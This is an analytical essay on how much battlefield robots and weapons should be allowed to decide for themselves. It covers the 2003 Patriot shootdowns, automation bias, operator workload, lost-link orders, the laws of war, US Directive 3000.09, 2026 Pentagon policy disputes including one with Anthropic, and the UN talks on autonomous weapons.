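A robot that needs permission to act can do nothing while its link to the operator is down. To judge a target, the operator needs at least one clear picture and often video, as Breaking Defense points out. The fast connection that carries video is easy to jam. According to The Cipher Brief, most systems use autonomy to steer a drone over its final stretch, navigate through jamming or avoid collisions, and few use it to choose targets. Jamming is therefore a good reason to delegate movement and tracking,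 but a weaker reason to delegate target selection, which armies under heavy jamming have mostly managed without doing.

Drone operators are targets. Since 2024 a Russian drone unit called Rubicon has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Wounded soldiers can wait one to three days for evacuation. Mykhailo Fedorov, as defence minister, said Ukraine needed to get its drone operators off the battlefield, and his first aim was to let them fly from anywhere in the country. Distance would then protect them without any need for autonomy. In late 2025 armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people steered them from safe locations and reloaded them every 48 hours. The danger to operators is therefore an argument for autonomy mainly where a long-distance link can't be maintained.

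The shortage of people is a better argument. Fedorov said on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were avoiding mobilisation. Frontline units have 50–60% of their authorised strength, and some have as little as 30%. Remote control does little to relieve the shortage. The US Army's experimental Robotic Combat Vehicles each needed a remote driver and a remote gunner. One person can look after several vehicles only if the vehicles do most of the driving.

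Speed matters most in air defence. If a person takes 20 seconds to look at a picture and decide, an attack drone flying at 180 km/h covers a kilometre in that time. When dozens of drones arrive together, waiting for a person to approve each attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without that approval. The patrol is under much less time pressure, because the truck at the junction travels about 170 m in 20 seconds and the camera can still see it.

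### What interruptions cost

Some years ago, DARPA and the US Army used simulation to explore the drawbacks of human supervision in a programme called SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit). It modelled a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with swarms of drones and ground robots that could organise themselves, recognise threats and deal with them. According to Breaking Defense, an expert on the programme told an Army conference that people "constantly want to interrupt" the machines.

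The expert and other participants described three problems with close supervision. Interruptions slowed the robots, and the expert called the time for sending a picture and waiting for a person to press a button "an eternity at machine speed". Interruptions also made the robots dependent on the network. Finally, people who keep directing an AI limit it to tactics that people would think of, whereas software that plays thousands of simulated battles sometimes finds good tactics that nobody had considered.

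The expert said that an AI slowed to human speed would lose, but the report gives no delay in seconds and no count of battles lost. The simulations are evidence that people interrupt, but they don't establish how much harm the interruptions do. They also took place in a radically simplified world, where software has few chances to mistake a tractor for a tank, so an interruption wastes time and rarely prevents a mistake. The AI's ability to find new tactics is also a reason for supervision, since the same kind of search led EURISKO to blow up its own ships.

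A senior Army scientist at the conference compared the robots' decisions to a car engine's calculation of how much fuel to inject at each moment, and said he should not take part in such decisions. The comparison fits the ground robot's wheel speeds and the tracker's arithmetic, because a person has no information that would improve them. It doesn't fit a decision to fire at the truck, because the operator may know that a neighbouring unit's supply truck is late, and the software may lack that information.

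### Do supervisors catch mistakes?

Supporters of close supervision argue that people notice errors, understand context and can answer for the result. A person can connect a ceasefire announcement on the radio with the truck on the screen, or recognise that a man waving his arms wants help. These are advantages over any current recognition system. But operators can use them only if they form their own view, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

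*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images. A robot then gave its opinion, and some of its disagreements were random. Participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed, although its disagreement told them nothing about the image. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and a more humanlike robot was only modestly more persuasive than the least humanlike one. A person who is right 70% of the time but gives way to every random objection would be right in only 30% of the cases where the robot objects.

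*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI went on making the same kind of error as the AI after the researchers took it away. An operator who has spent months with software that labels farm trailers as rocket launchers may start to mistake trailers for launchers himself, so switching off the software would not immediately restore his judgement.

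Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work that fitted their own jobs, and the studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence of it.

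A trained drone operator is more like those experts than like an online worker. But he may be exhausted and looking at a dozen warm pixels, and according to the survey, harder tasks can increase the bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that officers may be especially prone to it, because fast battles push them to hand decisions to AI and few have the technical training to understand where it goes wrong. The paper also discusses the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should take it. Algorithm aversion may explain some of the interruptions in SESU.

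At least when someone wants to use force, the software should show the operator the picture and ask what he sees before it displays the recogniser's label. This precaution takes almost no effort. Suppose the recogniser mislabels ten vehicles, and an operator who looked at the pictures without labels would catch eight of the mistakes. If seeing the label first leads him to accept seven of those eight, he catches only one.

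### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who led later research on the incidents, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human only on the loop, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

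Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected on a missile's trajectory would have been an enemy warhead, but Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault and didn't reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

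According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also taught them to recognise general threats, not the specific threats from Iraq or the signs of a false alarm. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about air traffic that would probably have helped them to recognise the Tornado. Although they had the power to decide, they had little information beyond the computer's classification.

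As a check, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made them ready. Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare and believed that a launch would require a further human decision, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

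Enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft, so false alarms were likely even at a low error rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the missile-defense software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control.

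The Board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

To tighten supervision after the second shooting, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission, which often takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is coming. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more missiles came.

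Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's research, described an operator's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that training alone can prepare people for this, since nobody stays alert for long when nothing happens. He argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. His view deserves weight because he warned the Army of these dangers in 1992. He accepts the need for automation, since a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot, but he wants crews to learn from difficult cases and discover for themselves when the system is wrong.

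The patrol's operator therefore needs the drone's pictures and his own knowledge of friendly movements, as well as the planner's labels. His training should include plenty of false alarms. His screen should show, beside each order, what the robot will do on its own once he sends it.

### Twelve robots and one operator

Even an alert, well-trained operator can review only so much. Suppose an army gives one person twelve robots, and each raises an alert every 3 minutes (180 seconds) that takes 20 seconds to review. The share of his time that the alerts need is

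$$\frac{12 \times 20}{180} \approx 1.33$$

or 133%. He would be a third over capacity without ever drinking a cup of coffee or answering the radio.

Nine robots would need exactly 100% of the operator's capacity, which is too much because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and he takes them in order, the queue grows long well before he reaches full capacity.

| Robots | Share of the operator's time | Average wait before he starts a review |
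|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 5 s |
| 6 | 67% | 20 s |
| 8 | 89% | 80 s |
| 9 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 12 | 133% | Grows by 20 s every minute |

With twelve robots, an alert raised after an hour waits about 20 minutes for an answer. If the robots instead stop until the operator answers, the queue stays short, but each robot stands still at least a quarter of the time. The operator can also keep up by working without a break and spending 15 seconds on each alert, but the easiest way to work that fast is to approve whatever the software proposes.

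A second operator, if the army had one available, would bring the load down to 67% each. Another solution is to cut the number of alerts. Suppose two out of three concern movement, such as a patch of tall grass or a puddle, and the planner is allowed to handle those without the operator. Each robot then alerts the operator every 9 minutes, and the twelve together need 44% of one person's time. Delegating movement gives the operator time to look properly at the truck, so people who want close supervision of force have a reason to support it.

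The same calculation applies to a much-cited Ukrainian figure. Avengers, an AI system that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate the targets. An article in The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts will approve results they can't meaningfully re-examine. At 20 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 67 hours, which is less than two full-time analysts work in a week. At five minutes each, they take 1,000 hours, a week's work for 25. Whether people can check that many detections properly depends on how long a proper check takes, how many people do it and whether the detections all arrive on the night of an offensive. The article gives none of these, and the weekly total alone doesn't show that the checks are meaningless.

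### When the link fails

At 04:40 the ground robot loses its radio link on a dry track 1 km short of the junction. Stopping was usually the best instruction when the flood left the robot no permitted move. Here it can still move without breaking any rule about where it may go, so the commander has a real choice when deciding in advance what it should do if the link fails.

| Instruction | What the commander gains | What can go wrong |
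|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot stays where she last knew it to be | Nobody watches the junction, and an enemy may find the robot |
| Return | She recovers the robot and its recordings, and the link may come back on the way | An enemy can send every robot home by jamming it |
| Continue under the last orders | The robot reaches the junction on time and records the traffic | Nobody can correct it or call it back, and its reports may come too late |

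The commander sent the robot to find out who is using the junction before her company moves at first light. If the robot loses its link and continues, which looks best for the mission, she learns nothing until it comes back. Stopping is safest for the villagers, but it wastes the patrol if the link is only blocked by a hill.

A combination would probably serve her better. She could order the robot to go back to the last place where the link worked, send what it has recorded and wait five minutes for an answer. If none comes, it may drive to the junction, watch until 05:15 and bring its recordings back before the company leaves. The order sets a time for the robot to return, so she knows roughly where it is and when to assume it is lost. The drone can't hover for long, so its order also has to allow for its battery.

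Losing contact with a robot is more serious when it is armed. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked whether a machine that loses contact should come home, attack targets people had planned beforehand, or attack new ones it finds. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) reads current US policy as requiring a weapon to return to base or destroy itself if it needs new guidance and can't get it.

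Permission to keep driving and permission to fire are separate, and the order can let one lapse without the other. An armed robot at the junction could keep watching after the link fails, with its weapon disabled until a person is back in contact. The battery that shot down the Tornado shows why this separation matters. It could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, yet its standing rules still allowed it to fire in self-defence. Its crew carried on under their last orders, much as a robot would.

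### Control or command

*Meaningful human control* is the most familiar standard for supervising autonomous weapons, although nobody has settled its definition. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight by a person who can intervene in what the system does. They pass on four elements that most versions share:

- The operators have training and clear information about the system and its surroundings.
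- A person can intervene, with enough time to understand the situation first.
- Engineers have tested the system and found it predictable and reliable.
- Someone is accountable at each stage, from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues object that constant oversight needs constant communication, which an enemy can disrupt, and that it slows down machines that armies want for their speed. Under their alternative, *meaningful human command*, a person states the purpose and limits of the mission, and the machine makes its own decisions within them. The term comes from an earlier paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed something somewhat different: "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients write in case they can no longer speak for themselves.

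A fictional story illustrates the proposal. A soldier needs urgent surgery, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky, so his commander orders a ground robot to take him to hospital. The robot proposes a fast but exposed route, a partly hidden one, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander picks the partly hidden route. The robot must report if its risk of detection rises above normal, and notify her with a recommendation if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%.

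Dry ground makes the robot raise dust, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey and is within its limit. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track, and the way round adds 7%. It sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour without waiting. Partway round, it regains contact and the commander approves the detour, and the robot gets the soldier to the hospital.

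The robot's choice seems right. On an hour's drive, the 5% limit allows three extra minutes and the detour adds just over four, and few commanders would let a man bleed to save 72 seconds. But the story makes delegation easy to defend, because the robot exceeds a limit that a commander would gladly relax, and its commander agrees afterwards. If the detour had instead crossed an area that she had closed because her own engineers had mined it, the same freedom to exceed her limits could have killed the patient.

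The order was also unclear about whether the robot should wait for an answer after notifying the commander, and whether the 5% applied to each detour or to the whole journey. She could have solved both problems with one more sentence: "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10% in total, but you may not enter a closed area." This is close to Devitt's idea. The robot needs no discretion to override its orders because a person has already decided which limits it may relax. The planner can accept some delay but must treat the minefield as a hard constraint.

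Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise the ratings they took from Bunker. They now give a qualified "yes" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, where he had answered "yes and no". The story illustrates what they mean by these principles, but it isn't evidence that a real machine would meet them, because they invented the robot and its actions.

The two standards are closer in practice than the debate suggests. Of the four elements of meaningful human control, only the ability to intervene needs a communications link during the mission. The other three, training, testing and accountability, matter at least as much under meaningful human command, because there may be nobody to correct a mistake. Losing the ability to intervene is a minor problem with an unarmed robot on a deserted track, but with an armed robot it may mean that nobody can stop an attack on people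 who have just surrendered.

### Who answers for a mistake

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch argues that when a robot makes a tragic mistake, it won't be clear whether to hold responsible the person who launched it, its designer or its builder. The *responsibility gap* argument turns this worry into a case against autonomous weapons:

1. A person deserves blame for a death only if she could have foreseen and prevented it.
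2. When software decides, the commander may have been unable to foresee the decision, and so may the people who built and tested the machine. The software itself can't deserve blame.
3. Some wrongful deaths will therefore leave nobody who deserves blame, and an army shouldn't use weapons that cause such deaths.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The chain exists, but everyone in it could have contributed without doing enough wrong to deserve the blame.

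In the Tornado case, a series of failures ended with nobody held at fault. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications and the fault in the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. People had made the decision to fire, so a gap in responsibility can evidently open without an autonomous weapon. This weakens the argument against autonomy, but also the argument that having a person decide to fire ensures that someone will answer for the result.

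Another reply is to hold the commander responsible regardless of what she could have foreseen, as the Army's doctrine of command already does. This gives her a strong reason to be careful. A West Point cadet who had programmed small robot tanks to burst balloons told the Center for Public Integrity that the machines were "still a liability", because commanders would ultimately be accountable for them. He doubted that many people would want to be the first to use one for real.

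An army may punish whoever is nearest when a system fails. After Patriot shot down the F-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. An operator who supervises twelve robots at 133% of his capacity is in a similar position, because he is formally responsible for more alerts than anyone could review.

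Blame is different from the duty to answer for what happened, which includes explaining it, compensating the victims and correcting the cause. An army can assign that duty before the mission even when nobody will deserve punishment. If the ground robot runs over a villager, the company commander can explain why she sent it, and the engineers can explain why it failed to stop. This may be enough for movement, because people already accept that some vehicle accidents are nobody's crime. It's less satisfying for a robot that chooses whom to shoot, since the victim's family may reasonably want to know who decided that he should die.

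### Deveraux's four conditions

Deveraux tries to assign these duties in advance. Like Schraagen, he objects to judging human control only by the last moments of an attack. His monograph for the US Army War College proposes four "pillars" for the use of autonomous weapons, and most would also suit the unarmed patrol.

*Certification* means training and testing the people who plan for and operate the weapons. Deveraux wants to put one organisation in charge, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, and to create a formal qualification based on coursework and simulated missions. The Patriot case suggests that what the training covers matters as much as the certificate. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training was still one of the causes.

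*Authority* means stating which commanders may release which weapons. Deveraux would leave the most controversial weapons, those that would operate deep in enemy territory, to a division or a joint task force, and let brigades or even battalions use the others. He argues that a lawful attack plan by a trained and certified staff involves enough human judgement to justify a launch. He also warns that reserving every decision for the most senior officials would make a battlefield weapon too slow to use.

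*Restrictions* limit where, when and against what a weapon may act. Each mission would have a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Some targets might be banned altogether, such as people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, although blanket bans could make the weapons much less useful.

*Accountability* means a fixed procedure for reporting and investigating mistakes. Deveraux suggests a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety, so that designers and trainers learn from each case. He doesn't think a commander should lose her job over every failure.

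His own historical examples show how much the restrictions matter. In 2003 the US Army fired artillery shells that released small munitions over Iraqi forces. Each munition searched an area about 150 m across for a vehicle to strike, and together they destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Around the same time, the Pentagon successfully tested a munition that could fly around looking for targets over a much wider area, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, says leaders feared mistakes, especially as the search grew larger or longer. An officer who can judge quite well what is in a 150 m circle now can't do the same for a whole district half an hour ahead.

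Deveraux's broader claim is much less helpful. He says a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when to use it. By that definition, a landmine is still under human control ten years after the soldiers who laid it have left, and so is a drone whose tracker has switched from a tank to a tractor. Since every weapon meets this standard, a commander can't use it to judge whether she is supervising hers well enough.

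The four pillars don't depend on that claim, and their most useful item may be the limit on how long the robot can operate without contact. A company commander who approves a plan at 22:00 can't account for a family that drives home at 04:50. The longer the robot is out of contact, the less relevant her decision is to what it finds, so an armed robot should have a much shorter limit than one that only watches the road.

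## What law and policy allow to be delegated

The patrol's two machines carry no weapons, so the company commander can leave their driving, terrain reading and tracking to software without triggering the main rules on autonomous weapons. Those rules become relevant when a machine chooses a target or uses force against it. The laws of war, American policy and treaty proposals all focus on these steps, but they differ on how much of the choosing a machine may do.

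### Three duties in attack

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to every weapon, including those that use software. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out an attacker's duties in the most detail. The United States never joined it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat him as one. *Proportionality* forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. *Precaution* requires the people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if they find they were wrong.

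People must fulfil all three duties, but the Protocol does not specify how long before impact they must decide or how precisely they must pick the target. If a machine chooses the target, the person who set its rules has to fulfil the duties earlier and with less information.

Suppose the commander wants to let an armed drone attack any vehicle on the road that its software labels as military. To comply with the principle of distinction, she needs to know how often the label is right on that road. On the quiet country road, where military vehicles were rare, four out of five attacks would hit a vehicle that wasn't military. She could not lawfully authorize those attacks, however well the software performed in its maker's trials.

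Proportionality is harder to judge in advance. An officer who approves one strike can look at where the truck is, but the commander would have to decide for every point on the road. If the road passes a school, a strike that is acceptable in the wood may be excessive near the school, so she has to exclude that stretch from the permitted area. Software can follow that kind of area rule.

To meet the duty of precaution, the commander needs either a way to cancel the attack or a time limit short enough that what she knew at launch still holds. If a jammer cuts the link, nobody can cancel the attack. Even if the duty covers only what is feasible, she knew about the jamming before the launch and could have ordered a shorter flight or used another weapon.

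The Protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those without an attack. A commander who sends a 12-ton robot through a village street at 40 km/h might breach this duty even if the robot is unarmed. The duty is vague, but she may delegate the steering if she has taken reasonable care over the route and speed.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on the subject. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long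 as the operator decides what to engage.

The operator can select a group instead of a single object. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. This makes the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three people, hard to classify. If the Russian operators told the drone to attack propane tanks wherever it found them, it was autonomous by the American definition. If they chose the propane tanks at that one gas station, they could argue that they had selected a specific group and that the drone was only semi-autonomous.

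The classification also depends on how soldiers use a weapon. A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. A careless crew could bring the same missile closer to being an autonomous weapon without changing its software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

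The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A 2018 American government paper explained that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility is sensible, because a crew facing thirty missiles can't use the same procedure as an officer looking at one truck, but it also makes a breach very hard to prove.

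The directive's procedures are stricter. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before an armed service fields it. The officials must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request the operator's input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected surroundings requires a new review.

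Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or robots by attacking objects rather than people, which would cover a ship's gun such as Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in an urgent case. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver. This partly addresses the criticism, but the Pentagon doesn't have to notify the public.

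### The Red Cross's definition and limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition as the Pentagon. Under it, an autonomous weapon's sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape or speed, and its software compares them with a target profile that people prepared beforehand. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, the Red Cross does not necessarily class a system that uses AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis as an autonomous weapon.

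The two bodies disagree about what should follow from the definition. According to Anews, the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. In 2021 it proposed limiting the targets of those other weapons to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of their use, keeping them away from civilians, and having a human supervisor who can intervene.

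The Phalanx gun would probably be allowed because incoming missiles are plainly military and sailors supervise it, but the drones that reportedly killed everything they found near Bakhmut would not be.

The proposed ban has a practical reason to treat tanks and people differently, despite the objection that it would let a weapon kill three soldiers inside a tank but not target one standing beside it. A tank remains recognisable as a tank whatever its crew intend, but software would have to work out from a person's behaviour whether he is a farmer, a soldier or a soldier who has just surrendered. A crew that climbs out of its tank would also gain the protection of the ban.

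### Is the line in the right place?

These instruments treat the functions as follows.

| Function | Laws of war | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Constant care to spare civilians | Unarmed platforms exempt; on armed ones, self-driving alone triggers no senior review | Navigation alone not covered |
| Terrain detection | Same general duty | Same as movement | Same as movement |
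| Tracking | No separate rule, but attackers must verify the target | Allowed in semi-autonomous weapons | Allowed if a person decides on force |
| Target selection | Only military targets | An operator selects, or the weapon needs senior review unless exempt | Ban on targeting people, restrictions for objects |
| Engagement | Proportionality, and a duty to call off a mistaken attack | Timing and guidance may be automatic after an operator selects | Same as target selection |

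There are good reasons not to restrict autonomous navigation. Getting lost does not in itself harm anyone. A rule against autonomous driving would stop armies from using robots to clear mines or carry the wounded, and it would not restrict Phalanx, which is dangerous without any AI. Rules based on functions also remain usable when the software changes, because lawyers can ask who selected the target without knowing how the neural network works.

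The Pentagon applies similar reasoning to purchases. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, while non-weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review.

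Directive 3000.09 exempts the patrol's unarmed drone and the mortar section's unguided bombs, so it apparently doesn't apply to a strike on the truck. Yet the officer might approve the strike because the drone's software labelled the truck as military. The laws of war still require him to check the target, but the directive doesn't require anyone to test the labelling software as thoroughly as the software in an armed drone.

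Movement can also be part of an attack. If a robot carries a warhead, a steering error like the one reported in Zaporizhzhia can kill people even if a person properly selected the target.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Testing would then cover this software, where many of the errors begin. But almost any camera, map or radio network can contribute to an attack, so reviewers might have to examine a large share of an army's computers.

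A narrower change would require weapon-grade testing for any recogniser whose labels soldiers use to approve strikes, and for the steering software of any robot that carries a warhead. The current line is correctly drawn around the decision that most needs a person, but it's a poor guide to which software needs testing.

### American policy in 2026

In April 2026, without telling the public, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News read the document and quoted a new chapter on the future in a report carried by NDTV. The chapter describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop instead of in it. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely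 autonomous systems."

The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that require clear ethical guidelines, but supplies none. It holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas, whatever automated tools they use. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true because the chapter is about the future, but the chapter shows that the Pentagon is prepared to give up the human in the loop, which it regards as present practice.

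President Donald Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new version must respect the chain of command, and the secretary must review it every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop would meet that definition, so the wording allows the change that the targeting doctrine anticipates.

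The secretary's 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. An unpublished version may exist, given how the Pentagon handled the targeting doctrine. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell anyone else.

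On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of such machines. It should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission covers building and supplying unmanned systems and includes no new rule on who selects targets.

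Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are also considering ending the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official's reason was that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop."

### Anthropic's attempt to set its own limits

A software supplier can try to restrict its product's use by contract. Anthropic supplied its Claude language models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations in Iran. According to AP, the company asked for contract terms that would bar the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* instead reports that Anthropic refused changes that removed existing safeguards, which would mean that the Pentagon asked for new terms.

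Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for the limit on weapons: the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and humans should make the final decision to use force. The reliability concern deserves buyers' attention because a developer has unusually good information on how its own models fail. Better models could resolve that concern, but not the second, which doesn't depend on the error rate.

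Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful. The June memorandum later added a military reason, requiring contracts to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. A unit could lose people if its planning software stopped working mid-mission because a supplier objected. There is also a democratic argument for Hegseth's position, because Amodei is unelected, while voters and Congress can hold a president to account for how the armed forces fight.

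The dispute escalated quickly. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

The military's reason is a convincing objection to a remote off switch but a weaker one to a limit that both sides accept before the work starts, because commanders can plan around such a limit and buy another product for the excluded task. If the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, as the Pentagon claimed in a statement to Bloomberg, Anthropic's limit on weapons would not have interfered with anything the military was then doing. The dispute over weapons was therefore mainly about who may rule out a future use.

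Contracts are also an unreliable way to protect the public. Anthropic's terms bind only its own customers, and a competitor can accept work that Anthropic refuses. Anthropic might also never learn that someone had broken its terms on a classified network.

The memorandum makes such limits riskier for suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. The text covers only a repeated pattern of conduct and doesn't mention suppliers that just ask for a restriction, but few companies will want to go to court over that difference.

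### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. Its 128 member states must all agree before they can adopt anything.

In September 2026 an expert group met in Geneva to settle a text that could lead to negotiations. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. Delegates argued over a section on human judgement and control and over the word "lethality". If a treaty covered only weapons designed to kill, a state might claim that it didn't apply to a drone that attacks fuel tanks.

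The group agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, told Reuters that the United States and Russia had watered down the result. A common definition is still useful because states can't restrict a class of weapon until they agree what belongs to it, but it doesn't determine what anyone may do with the weapons.

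The decision on negotiations came at a review conference that opened on 16 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, three proposals were in play:

- The chair wanted two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol.
- The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.
- Britain, Germany and France wanted to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would bind.

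Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

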